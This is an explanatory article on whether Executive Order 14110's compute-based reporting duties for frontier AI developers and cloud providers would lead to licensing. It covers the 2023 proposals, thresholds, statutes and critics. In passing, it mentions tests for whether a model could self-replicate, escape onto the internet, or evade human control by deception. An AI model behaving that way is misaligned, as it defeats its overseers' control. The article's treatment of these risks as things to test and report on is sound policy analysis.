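# Predictions that Executive Order 14110's reporting duties would lead to AI licensing

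## Reporting, licensing, and the licensing proposals of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government what they were building. Critics predicted that this reporting duty would grow into a requirement to get the government's approval before building them. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still argue about the prediction because his own administration gained a say over the release of new models in 2026.

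Opponents of licensing thought it would do serious damage, and several had explained why before the order existed. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argued that letting only licensed firms build the best models would benefit the firms already at the top. According to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that stopping unlicensed developers would take "Orwellian" levels of surveillance. For anyone who held these views, even a mild reporting rule was bad if it led to licensing.

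People who doubted the prediction also had something to lose, because blocking the reporting duties would deny the government information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that regulators who lack insight into an industry tend to regulate the wrong things and write rules that backfire. If reporting does not tend to lead to licensing, blocking it for fear of licensing keeps the government uninformed without preventing anything. This is the usual problem with slippery-slope arguments. They oppose a measure that may be acceptable in itself because it makes a worse one more likely, so their strength depends on how much it raises that likelihood.

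### From giving notice to asking permission

Several kinds of duty lie between no regulation at all and a licence to train a model.

| Duty | What the law demands | Everyday example | Can the government refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell an authority before starting | A US homeowner calls a hotline before digging, so that utilities can mark their buried pipes | No |
| Reporting | Give an authority specified information, once or regularly | A listed company files annual and quarterly financial reports | No |
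| Required testing | Have the product tested and document the result | A toy maker sends its toys to an accredited laboratory before selling them | No, though selling a toy that fails is illegal |
| Approval before release | Wait for an authority's assent before selling or publishing | A drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine | Yes |
| Approval before training | Wait for assent before making the thing at all | A utility needs a licence before it builds a nuclear power plant | Yes |

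The decisive difference between licensing and reporting is that a licensing authority can refuse permission. A listed company can expect a penalty for filing late or lying in its accounts, but it may carry on with its business after truthfully reporting something unwelcome. A drug company can submit a complete and honest application and still be refused approval. A licence applicant must also wait for a decision, whereas a company that has filed a report can go ahead without a reply.

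Required testing is the murkiest case. The toy maker has to meet a standard that somebody wrote down in advance, and no official has to agree before the toys reach the shops. If officials could decide after the test whether the result was good enough, the same laboratory work would be part of an approval system. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define "approval regulation" in just this way, as a required minimum of experiments plus a government licence that depends at least partly on them. (They doubt that the drug model, applied simply, suits AI, in part because it is hard to say what the regulated product would be.)

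A government can also stop a company without a licensing law. Anderljung and colleagues describe supervisory authorities that can fine companies or exclude them from a market after a violation, even if the companies needed no permission to enter it. US securities regulators, for instance, can bar a person from serving as a director of a public company. Under a licensing law, a company must get permission before it enters the market.

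Licensed industries also file reports, so none of this settles the argument over the prediction. Anderljung and colleagues note that in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, a firm typically needs permission to begin, must then report regularly, and must follow safety rules throughout. A reporting form may look the same whether or not it is part of a licensing system. Legal scholars do distinguish between the two. The essay *AI Regulation*, for example, assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four distinct proposals. But this legal distinction doesn't answer the critics, who claimed that reporting would lead to licensing.

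### Training compute and model weights

Each of these duties needs a rule for which models it covers, and much of the debate in 2023 focused on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model.

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers called weights, which are useless at the start of training. A computer gives the model a piece of text, checks how well it predicts what comes next, adjusts the weights to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations this takes, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of passes through the data as the main factors in this total.

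A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token, a token being a word or part of a word:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{12} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{26}$ operations, which is the reporting threshold in the 2023 order. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would take almost four months.

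Compute appeals to regulators mostly because training on this scale is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues point out that such computing is detectable and easy to measure, and that it depends on physical chips, which very few companies make and sellers can withhold. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share. A developer can also estimate the compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

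Compute is a crude measure of danger. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models, so a fixed threshold becomes less accurate at identifying the models it was meant to catch. A crude filter does little harm if it only triggers a reporting duty, but it does more if it bars developers from going ahead without a license.

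Training a model takes a lot of computing, but anyone who has a copy of the finished weights can run it without repeating the training. The weights are just a file, so a thief could copy them from a developer's servers, or an employee could leak them, before the model is released. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent this, so some proposals imposed requirements earlier.

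### What was on the table before the order

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). His opening statement had mentioned both the development and the release of models, so the proposal covered training as well as deployment. He also wanted each model to pass specific tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and he wanted independent auditors to check the results.

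When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to set the threshold for licensing, Altman answered that an amount of compute would be easiest, but that he would prefer to define it by dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. His proposal was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, and not for the models that existed at the time.

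The senators were receptive. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. The law firm Pillsbury listed both, along with Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency. The other two witnesses were divided. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, but when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence.

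Nine days later, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in a policy blueprint, *Governing AI*, and described much of how licensing would work. A developer would need one licence to train a highly capable model and another to deploy it, and the operator of the data centre would need its own. Compute would define "highly capable" until someone developed a test based on abilities.

Microsoft's blueprint is the most important document of 2023 for understanding the critics because it made reporting part of a licensing system. One condition for getting a licence was advance notice of large training runs. Data-centre operators would check who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and Microsoft suggested that these checks could help reassure regulators that developers held the right licences. It also floated the idea that operators report any use of computing power large enough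 to look like a major training run, so that a regulator could investigate. The government would use these reports to catch anyone training without a licence. The surveillance that worried Thierer is much the same system that Microsoft proposed for enforcement.

Microsoft had also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, so the two companies calling for licensing were partners as well as leaders in the field. This fitted the complaint about incumbents. Microsoft replied that developers could choose from several licensed data-centre vendors or qualify to run their own data centres. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing, conceded to Axios (2023) that smaller firms might struggle to comply. He thought the problem could be overcome but did not explain how.

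*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, was the most careful treatment of the question. It listed 24 authors, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim. The paper separated "visibility" (disclosure, reporting, audits and whistleblower protection) from enforcement, and treated licensing as one enforcement option alongside voluntary certification and after-the-fact penalties. A licence could apply either to an activity or to the company doing it. A deployment licence would work roughly as drug approval does. The paper suggested that a development licence might be a useful addition, because models could be stolen and companies use them internally before any public launch. Its precedents for control at that stage were experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they can be tested, and dangerous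 pathogens, whose holders must register and accept inspections.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" described licensing as warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said that requiring licensing for the models of 2023 could be excessive. It also warned that regulation can entrench incumbents, and that an agency without enough expertise may be captured by the industry it oversees. The paper suggested that governments could consider increasing visibility "today" and leave licensing until the risks justified it. This was intended as caution, since the later step might never come, but a critic could read it as a schedule for introducing licensing. One footnote quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to government, calling for a licensing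 regime that would let the government stop the free sharing of models above a certain size and capability.

In September, Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. Its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents, and they would have to register information about their models. The oversight body could audit applicants. GPT-4 was already on the market, so the proposal would have covered models that Altman, and Anderljung and colleagues, had wanted to exempt.

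Microsoft's president backed the framework before the two senators' subcommittee on 12 September. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, supported its licensing regime and repeated the company's case for licensed data centres and customer checks. On 24 October an advocacy group urged Congress to write the licences into law, in Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). Biden signed the order six days after that. (Blumenthal and Hawley did not drop the idea. Their bill of September 2025 would fine developers $1 million a day for deploying a model above $10^{26}$ operations without clearance, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).)

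After these proposals, it was reasonable to wonder what a new reporting duty was for. A government cannot enforce a training licence against developers it does not know about, so anyone who wanted licensing had a reason to want reporting first. But wanting reporting is a much weaker sign of wanting licensing. Public companies have filed financial reports under a 1934 law for some ninety years, and they still do not need a regulator's permission to launch an ordinary product. None of the four proposals came from the White House, so they are good evidence that influential people wanted licensing in 2023, but much weaker evidence that the administration did.

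## October 2023: what the order required

The order itself is better evidence of what the administration wanted. Most of Executive Order 14110 told federal agencies to write guidelines, conduct studies and plan hiring. Its demands on AI developers are in section 4.2, which takes up about two pages of the official text that the Federal Register (2023) printed on 1 November. That section gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies, so developers had no duty to report under the order until Commerce acted.

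### Reports from developers and cluster owners

Section 4.2(a) applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, or evading human control by deception. A model with safeguards against misuse could still meet the definition.

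A company with such a model, or plans for one, had to tell the government about any current or planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how it guarded them. These requirements fit the worry that a model could be stolen before release.

The company also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries and look for harmful behaviour, and describe what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Altman had wanted models to pass a self-replication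 test before release, but the order only required companies to report the results.

It is unclear whether the order required companies to test their models. The interim wording covers testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had done no testing had no results to send. The wording for the period after NIST's guidelines asks for the model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing", which seems to assume that the model has been tested. The law firm Covington told its clients that the order required red-teaming. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, concluded that it mandated neither tests nor security measures, although their introduction lists red-teaming among its requirements. They argued that the duty to report on tests and security measures still strongly pushed companies towards both, because no company wants to look irresponsible to its regulator.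 Their conclusion fits the interim text better than Covington's. It also implies that a reporting duty can change what companies do without giving officials the power to refuse them permission.

Section 4.2 of the order required information "on an ongoing basis", but it did not tie any report to a release date or make a company wait for a reply. The White House used stronger terms in its fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where it wrote that the measures would ensure that AI systems were safe "before companies make them public". Someone who read only the fact sheet could reasonably have expected the order to require approval before release. On the same day, a senior official gave a milder account in Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023), saying that the duty would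 apply to future models and would not restrict or remove any AI tool already on the market.

Section 4.2(a) separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and computing power. This duty applied to individuals as well as companies, whether or not they were training anything. Microsoft's May blueprint had also proposed duties for data-centre operators, but it would have required them to have a licence.

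### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) left it to Commerce to decide which models and clusters counted, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce also had to update the criteria regularly. Until it set its own, these applied:

| Who had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Developer of a model of any kind | More than $10^{26}$ operations of training compute |
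| Developer of a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than $10^{23}$ operations of training compute |
| Owner of a computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of $10^{20}$ operations a second for training AI, from machines in a single data centre with networking of over 100 Gbit/s |

The order counted both integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) and floating-point ones, so a developer could not get under the threshold by switching between them. It included a networking condition because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. A building full of slowly connected servers may have the same total computing power but be of little use for training a large model.

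The model and cluster thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full speed, would reach the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}\ \text{operations}}{10^{20}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11.6\ \text{days}$$

No real cluster runs at full speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, the same training run takes $2.5 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, or about 29 days. So the cluster duty covered machines that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

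Such a cluster needs 100,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, or about 320,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which Heim and Koessler put at 312 trillion operations a second.

A developer could still train a reportable model on a much smaller cluster. Twenty thousand of the faster chips at 40% utilisation would take about 145 days. The cluster's owner would have nothing to report, but the developer would have to report the model, because the model threshold depends on the total number of operations, not their speed. A developer who split such a run between two data centres, each below the cluster threshold, would also have to report the model.

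Heim and Koessler estimate that a $10^{26}$ run costs around $70 million. They assume a price of $1.80 an hour for each chip, which they call rather optimistic, and leave out staff and earlier experiments. At that price, the 29-day run above would cost about $125 million. On either figure, only a rich company could afford to train a general-purpose model that had to be reported.

Almost no one met the order's reporting threshold in November 2023. Experts told Axios that it would exclude nearly all the AI services then available, and Heim and Koessler found that developers had officially reported no model above it by July 2024. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold ten times lower, which probably did cover several existing models. But the compute used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, a rate that gives tenfold growth in around 20 months. The computing power a dollar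 bought was also doubling about every two years. If Commerce had left the threshold unchanged, it would soon have covered the leading developers and later some less wealthy ones.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower and would have covered much smaller organisations. A training run on one hundred chips at 40% utilisation could cross it in 29 days, for about $125,000. Heim and Koessler were unsure that a compute threshold made sense for biological models. There is little evidence that more compute reliably makes these models more capable, and specialised biological tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many developers. According to an outside estimate, one model had passed the threshold by July 2024. The definition's minimum of tens of billions of weights might have exempted some of these developers,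 but the interim threshold applied to "any model" trained with more compute than that threshold, and the order did not specify which rule prevailed.

Covington pointed out that Commerce could bring more models into scope by changing the thresholds. The order set no lower limit on them, so Commerce could have extended the reporting duty to far more companies without a new order from the president. This is a good reason to predict wider reporting but a weaker reason to predict licensing, because section 4.2(b) let Commerce change who had to report but did not let it require anyone to get permission.

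### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) covered companies that rent out computing power, which the order calls infrastructure as a service and most people call the cloud. For these companies, Commerce had to propose regulations, which is slower than requiring reports directly.

Under the regulations proposed for 4.2(c), an American cloud company would report to Commerce whenever a foreign person used its services to train a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The report had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until Commerce defined which models were capable enough, the rule covered any model that needed more than $10^{26}$ operations and was trained on a cluster at the $10^{20}$ threshold. Under 4.2(b), either threshold alone triggered a duty. A foreign customer who trained a model for 145 days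 on 20,000 chips would therefore have fallen outside the interim rule, while an American developer doing the same would have had to report. The interim rule had no lower threshold for biology models.

Some foreign companies rent American computing power and resell it to their own customers. American providers would have to forbid this unless the reseller also reported its foreign customers' large training runs. This is the only ban in section 4.2, and no official had to approve the training runs.

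Section 4.2(d), which had a 180-day deadline, would require American cloud providers to make sure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of every foreign person who opened an account, whether or not the account was for AI. The resellers would keep records of names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP address and time of each access. Covington thought this could amount to a know-your-customer programme for the cloud, like banks' identity checks. Commerce could exempt a provider from the rules for a particular reseller or type of account, for instance where it found good security practices.

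The cloud provisions of Biden's order built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The White House justified the earlier order by citing foreign hackers' use of American servers. That order directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on the direct foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden's order extended the checks to customers of resellers and reused several of the earlier definitions.

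Trump's order also provided for "special measures", which section 4.2 did not. These allowed Commerce to prohibit accounts or put conditions on them if it had reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person had a pattern of using or offering American cloud services for malicious hacking, or that a foreign jurisdiction had a significant number of such people. Although the measures did not depend on the size of a customer's AI model, they were the clearest power in this part of the law to refuse anyone computing, and they came almost three years before Biden's order.

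### The statutes behind the duties

A president needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies, and section 4.2 relied on two that gave the government very different powers.

For the reports from developers and cluster owners, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence. The order did not name a particular provision. Covington thought that the most relevant was section 705, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, under which the president can demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony for the purposes of the Act. Those purposes include studies of whether American industry can support national defence. (Whether the section stretched to regular reports from AI developers became a matter of dispute in 2024.)

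Anyone who wilfully fails to comply with section 705 faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is very small compared with the cost of a $70 million training run, but the prison term might deter executives. The president can also ask a court to order compliance. The penalties are for withholding information. Section 705 does not provide for permits, and a developer that reported in full would not break it by training its model.

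For the cloud rules, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law about foreign threats, and on a national emergency declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. Section 4.2(e) let Commerce use any of the president's powers under the Act that it needed to carry out those rules. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, the president can regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". The Act also lets the president demand records and reports, which is mostly what sections 4.2(c) and (d) did. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a violation involving a $70 million training run could cost $140 million.

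The statute behind the cloud rules allowed licensing, but only of dealings with a foreign element. The statute Biden used for American developers let the government ask them for information. The rules on foreign cloud customers therefore offered a more direct legal route to licensing than the developer reports, which drew most of the attention.

### How much of a licence was there?

The U.S. *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a licence broadly. The definition includes any agency permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission", and the Act counts denying, suspending and revoking these as licensing. The order's reporting duty was not a "registration" in this sense, because the list covers forms of permission and no developer had to appear on a government register before training a model.

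A licensing system normally has an application, a standard the applicant must meet, a decision, a power to refuse, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The order compares as follows.

| Part of a licence | Developers and cluster owners, 4.2(a)–(b) | Foreign cloud customers, 4.2(c)–(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | None, though reports on planned training would contain some of the same information | None; providers and resellers would report the training runs |
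| Standard | None; NIST's guidelines would cover how to test, without a pass mark | Minimum standards for checking identity, none for the model |
| Decision | None | Only on exemptions from the identity checks |
| Power to refuse | None | None over training runs; Trump's 2021 order provided for bans on accounts linked to hacking |
| Penalty for acting without permission | None; the penalty was for failing to report | None; the penalties were for breaking the reporting and identity rules |

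Two days after the signing, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not* reported that the order had no licensing regime for the most advanced models. It also said it was unclear what the government might do if it disliked a company's test results.

Section 4.2 did not provide for any government action when a report revealed a danger. A developer could report that its new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, then release the model the next day. Officials would at least know about the danger, and they could call the company, complain in public or look for another law to use. If companies got into the habit of waiting for officials to be satisfied, the result would be de facto licensing, where firms seek the government's assent although no law openly requires it. The order made this somewhat easier, because officials have to know about a model before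 they can object to it, but it did not set up any procedure for giving or withholding assent.

Other parts of the order offer better textual evidence for the critics. Section 4.4 required the Secretary of Homeland Security to study models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The resulting report to the president had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models. Section 4.6 required Commerce to consult the public and make policy and regulatory recommendations on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The administration also said in the fact sheet that "more action will be required" and that it would seek legislation from Congress.

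The administration was at least willing to consider rules on training and publication, which nobody could have inferred from the reporting duties alone. It had not decided what those rules should be. Under section 4.4 it sought options for oversight as well as regulation, and under section 4.6 it sought views on the benefits of open weights and on voluntary measures.

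## Late 2023: who predicted licensing, and by what reasoning

Critics attacked the order within hours of its release, and many expected heavier regulation to follow, but few predicted licensing. The full prediction was that AI developers would one day need the government's permission, and that the order's reporting duties would help bring this about. Most critics made at most one of these two claims.

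### The critics in their own words

*Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*, published by the libertarian magazine Reason the day after the signing, comes closest to the full prediction. Its author, Ronald Bailey, worried that the order's safety-testing rules "will quickly evolve" into a digital version of the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new medicines, which is licensing in the full sense. He did not explain how this would happen. He also thought that developers would have to comply with safety standards from NIST, but NIST's job was to write testing guidelines that had no pass mark.

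*The Stifling Potential of Biden’s Executive Order on AI*, Le's post for a Minnesota law journal, quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain and the education company Coursera. Ng feared "overhyped dangers of AI leading to reporting and licensing requirements that crush open source". (Open-source models are those whose weights anyone can download and modify.) He attributed both requirements to exaggerated fears, but did not say that reporting would lead to licensing. A sufficiently frightened government could introduce licensing without first collecting any reports.

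Ng came closer to a slippery-slope argument in a social media post, where he wrote that governments' reporting requirements tend to become more burdensome over time, though more burdensome reporting is still not licensing. He thought the order was not yet stifling start-ups but was a step in that direction. DeepLearning.AI, another company Ng founded, told its newsletter readers in *White House Moves to Regulate AI* that the order "prepares the way for national legislation", without saying what kind.

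Two weeks later Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free!*, urged governments not to outlaw open-source software, and mentioned neither the order nor licensing. He added that few of the senior American officials he met thought human extinction from AI was a realistic risk. This sits awkwardly with his earlier fear, since the officials who would have to be frightened into licensing were apparently not very frightened, at least of extinction. (Ng was friendlier to the order of 2026, which he described in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* as promoting AI development while taking account of security.)

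On the day the order was signed, Adam Thierer wrote the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, which warned of "bureaucratic permission slips before any new product or service could launch". He was describing licensing, though he did not use the word, and it would have covered far more than the largest models. He presented it as a possible danger and did not expect it to start with the reports. He thought agencies might gradually turn NIST's voluntary guide to managing AI risks into a "back-door regulatory regime", and he feared that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, might become the country's de facto AI regulator. In the R Street Institute's *Not Much ‘Intelligence’ in Biden’s AI Executive Order, Experts Say*, he called the order a blueprint for back-door regulation of computing.

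Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, treated licensing as one possibility among several. They wrote that the government's registry of large models "might be a stepping stone for licensing or liability requirements", where liability means making developers answer for what others do with their models. They thought the registry might equally serve purposes more compatible with openness. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already argued against licensing in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil and now AI as Normal Technology, so they had good reason to look for it in the order. They found no licensing requirement there, and on balance they judged the order good news for open models.

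Other critics warned of regulation in general. Reason's headline took the phrase "red tape wishlist" from Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a lobby group for technology companies. Reason also reported that he warned the order would let officials close down AI investments on a whim. Section 4.2 gave officials no such power. Some of NetChoice's members seem to have been less worried. Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023).

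In *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows business, called it a safe bet that agencies would answer the order's deadlines with a flood of recommendations to curtail the private use of AI. He also thought that phrases such as "safe and secure" would become "springboards for further regulations". Recommendations fall short of licences, and he did not say that licences would follow.

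The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organised a letter of protest to Biden and published it on 3 November. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and, according to the Maine newspaper Press Herald, the heads of the AI start-ups Replit and Mistral. Their main argument, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, was the danger that a few rich companies would come to dominate AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that reporting would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. The letter does not count as a forecast of licensing, because someone could share these worries and still expect the reporting duty to stay as it was.

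Not every critic of the order objected to its reporting duties. Abbott (2023), in *The Biden Executive Order on AI*, called the order a recipe for overregulation, mostly because of its passages on competition and discrimination. He said section 4, which contained the reporting duties, did not need discussion, and admitted that he was not qualified to judge its specialised topics. Howard, writing before the order, feared that a licensing board for AI might become the most powerful group in the world. Yet he recommended a disclosure duty for anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure, so he evidently did not think that every duty to inform the government leads to licensing.

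The following March, in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) took the complaint that Biden had exceeded his powers to a House subcommittee. That complaint is separate from the prediction of licensing, because a reporting duty can be unlawful even if it leads to nothing worse.

Some news readers may have believed that the order already required AI systems to be approved. The Press Herald story described a plan for "testing and approval guidelines", and the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government’s private sector regulation* (17 November 2023) described "premarket testing" requirements. Neither phrase accurately describes section 4.2, which imposes reporting duties.

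### Supporters who wanted the next step

Some of the best evidence for the critics' view came from supporters of the order. In January 2024 Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with others, called it an "important first step" in an article for Lawfare, a website on law and national security. They wrote that the reporting requirements would not be enough, and that the measures that might have to follow included "a licensing regime for the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI models". They suggested that a company should have to persuade a regulator that the danger from the riskiest systems was acceptable.

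Their July paper had put visibility first and licensing later, if at all, and now two of its authors credited the order with introducing the disclosure part. Microsoft had not changed its position either. When a reporter asked about the backlash to the order, it declined to comment but pointed to Brad Smith's testimony in favour of licensing.

None of these people worked for the administration. Anderljung and Korinek also said the rules might need to become lighter if AI proved less risky than they expected. Other supporters called the order a first step without having licensing in mind. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it "only a first step" in regulating AI, according to Progressive Hub's *Only a first step*. His next step could just as well have been a law on discrimination.

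### How one law makes another more likely

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, analysed arguments of this kind in "The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope" (*Harvard Law Review*, 2003). He defines a slippery slope as a situation in which one decision, which you may well like, makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision you oppose. The other people the critics worried about were future officials and legislators.

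The argument can be put as a comparison of costs. Suppose that a reporting duty does good worth $v$, that licensing would do harm $h$, and that reporting raises the probability of licensing from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The slope is then a good enough reason to oppose reporting only if

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times h > v$$

Someone who thinks licensing is 60% likely with or without the order has no slippery-slope reason to oppose the order, however much they dread licensing. If the order raises the probability from 10% to 12%, the slippery-slope objection succeeds only if licensing would do more than fifty times as much harm as reporting does good. Nobody in late 2023 put numbers on these probabilities, harms or benefits.

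Volokh's main contribution is a list of ways in which the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ can open up.

| Mechanism | How the first law helps the second | When it is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-lowering | It pays part of the second law's cost: a gun register tells the police where the guns are if a legislature later bans them | Some people oppose the second law only because it costs too much |
| Enforcement need | It visibly fails, and voters prefer a stricter law to a useless one | Repeal is less popular than tightening |
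| Equality | It treats one group differently, which comes to look unfair | Voters or judges see the two groups as alike |
| Attitude-altering | People take the law's existence as a sign that its principle is right | They have no firm opinion of their own |
| Small-change tolerance | Each further step seems too small to fight over | The path divides into many small steps |
| Political power | It weakens future opponents or strengthens future supporters: restrictions on guns may leave fewer gun owners to vote | The law really does change who has influence |
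| Political momentum | It makes a movement look strong, and legislators prefer to side with winners | They are unsure how strong the movement is |

### Five routes from a report to a licence

Many critics expected the reporting threshold to reach smaller developers over time, because Commerce would lower it or computing would get cheaper. *Safety First* (Wolfe 2023) quotes the investor Paul Graham, who saw the government heading towards "regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate".

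He was right about the direction, but individuals would not be able to afford a run at the threshold for a long time. Such a run cost roughly $70 million, and the price would have to fall by a factor of ten thousand to reach $7,000, which a hobbyist could pay. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, that would take about 27 years. At the faster rate in JD Supra's summary, a tenfold gain every few years, it would take about 12 years if "a few" means three. Both estimates assume that Commerce would never raise the threshold, although the order required it to update the criteria regularly.

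An opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* (2023), described a quicker way to catch small developers. Its author, the software engineer Dylan Dean, pointed out that the order did not say whether to add the compute spent on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further for a particular task, to the compute spent on the original. He worried about businesses that fine-tune Meta's Llama 2. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about two trillion tokens:

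$$6 \times 7 \times 10^{10} \times 2 \times 10^{12} \approx 8.4 \times 10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

That is less than 1% of the threshold. Even on a cumulative count, a small business would have had to use more than a hundred times as much computing for fine-tuning as Meta had used for the whole model. Dean had found a real gap in the drafting, but it affected almost nobody in 2023.

Volokh's small-change mechanism fits this route well, since hardly anyone would campaign over a modest change to the threshold's exponent. But a lower threshold only makes more developers file reports, and it would still take one of the other routes to turn the duty to report into a duty to get permission. Wider coverage could also make licensing less likely, because each newly covered developer would have a reason to lobby against it.

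**Information.** Officials might use what they learn from reports to set conditions. This resembles Volokh's gun register. Suppose a legislator thinks licensing would bring benefits $b$, while finding the developers costs $i$ and everything else about a licensing system costs $c$. Once a reporting duty has already paid for $i$, it changes the legislator's vote only if

$$c < b < i + c$$

So the route depends on the size of $i$. Police who want to confiscate guns need to find millions of owners, but in 2023 only a handful of companies could afford a training run at the threshold, and they were well known. The hard parts of licensing were passing a law, hiring people who could judge a model, and deciding what was safe enough. A registry of training runs would help only a little with these, though test results would help more.

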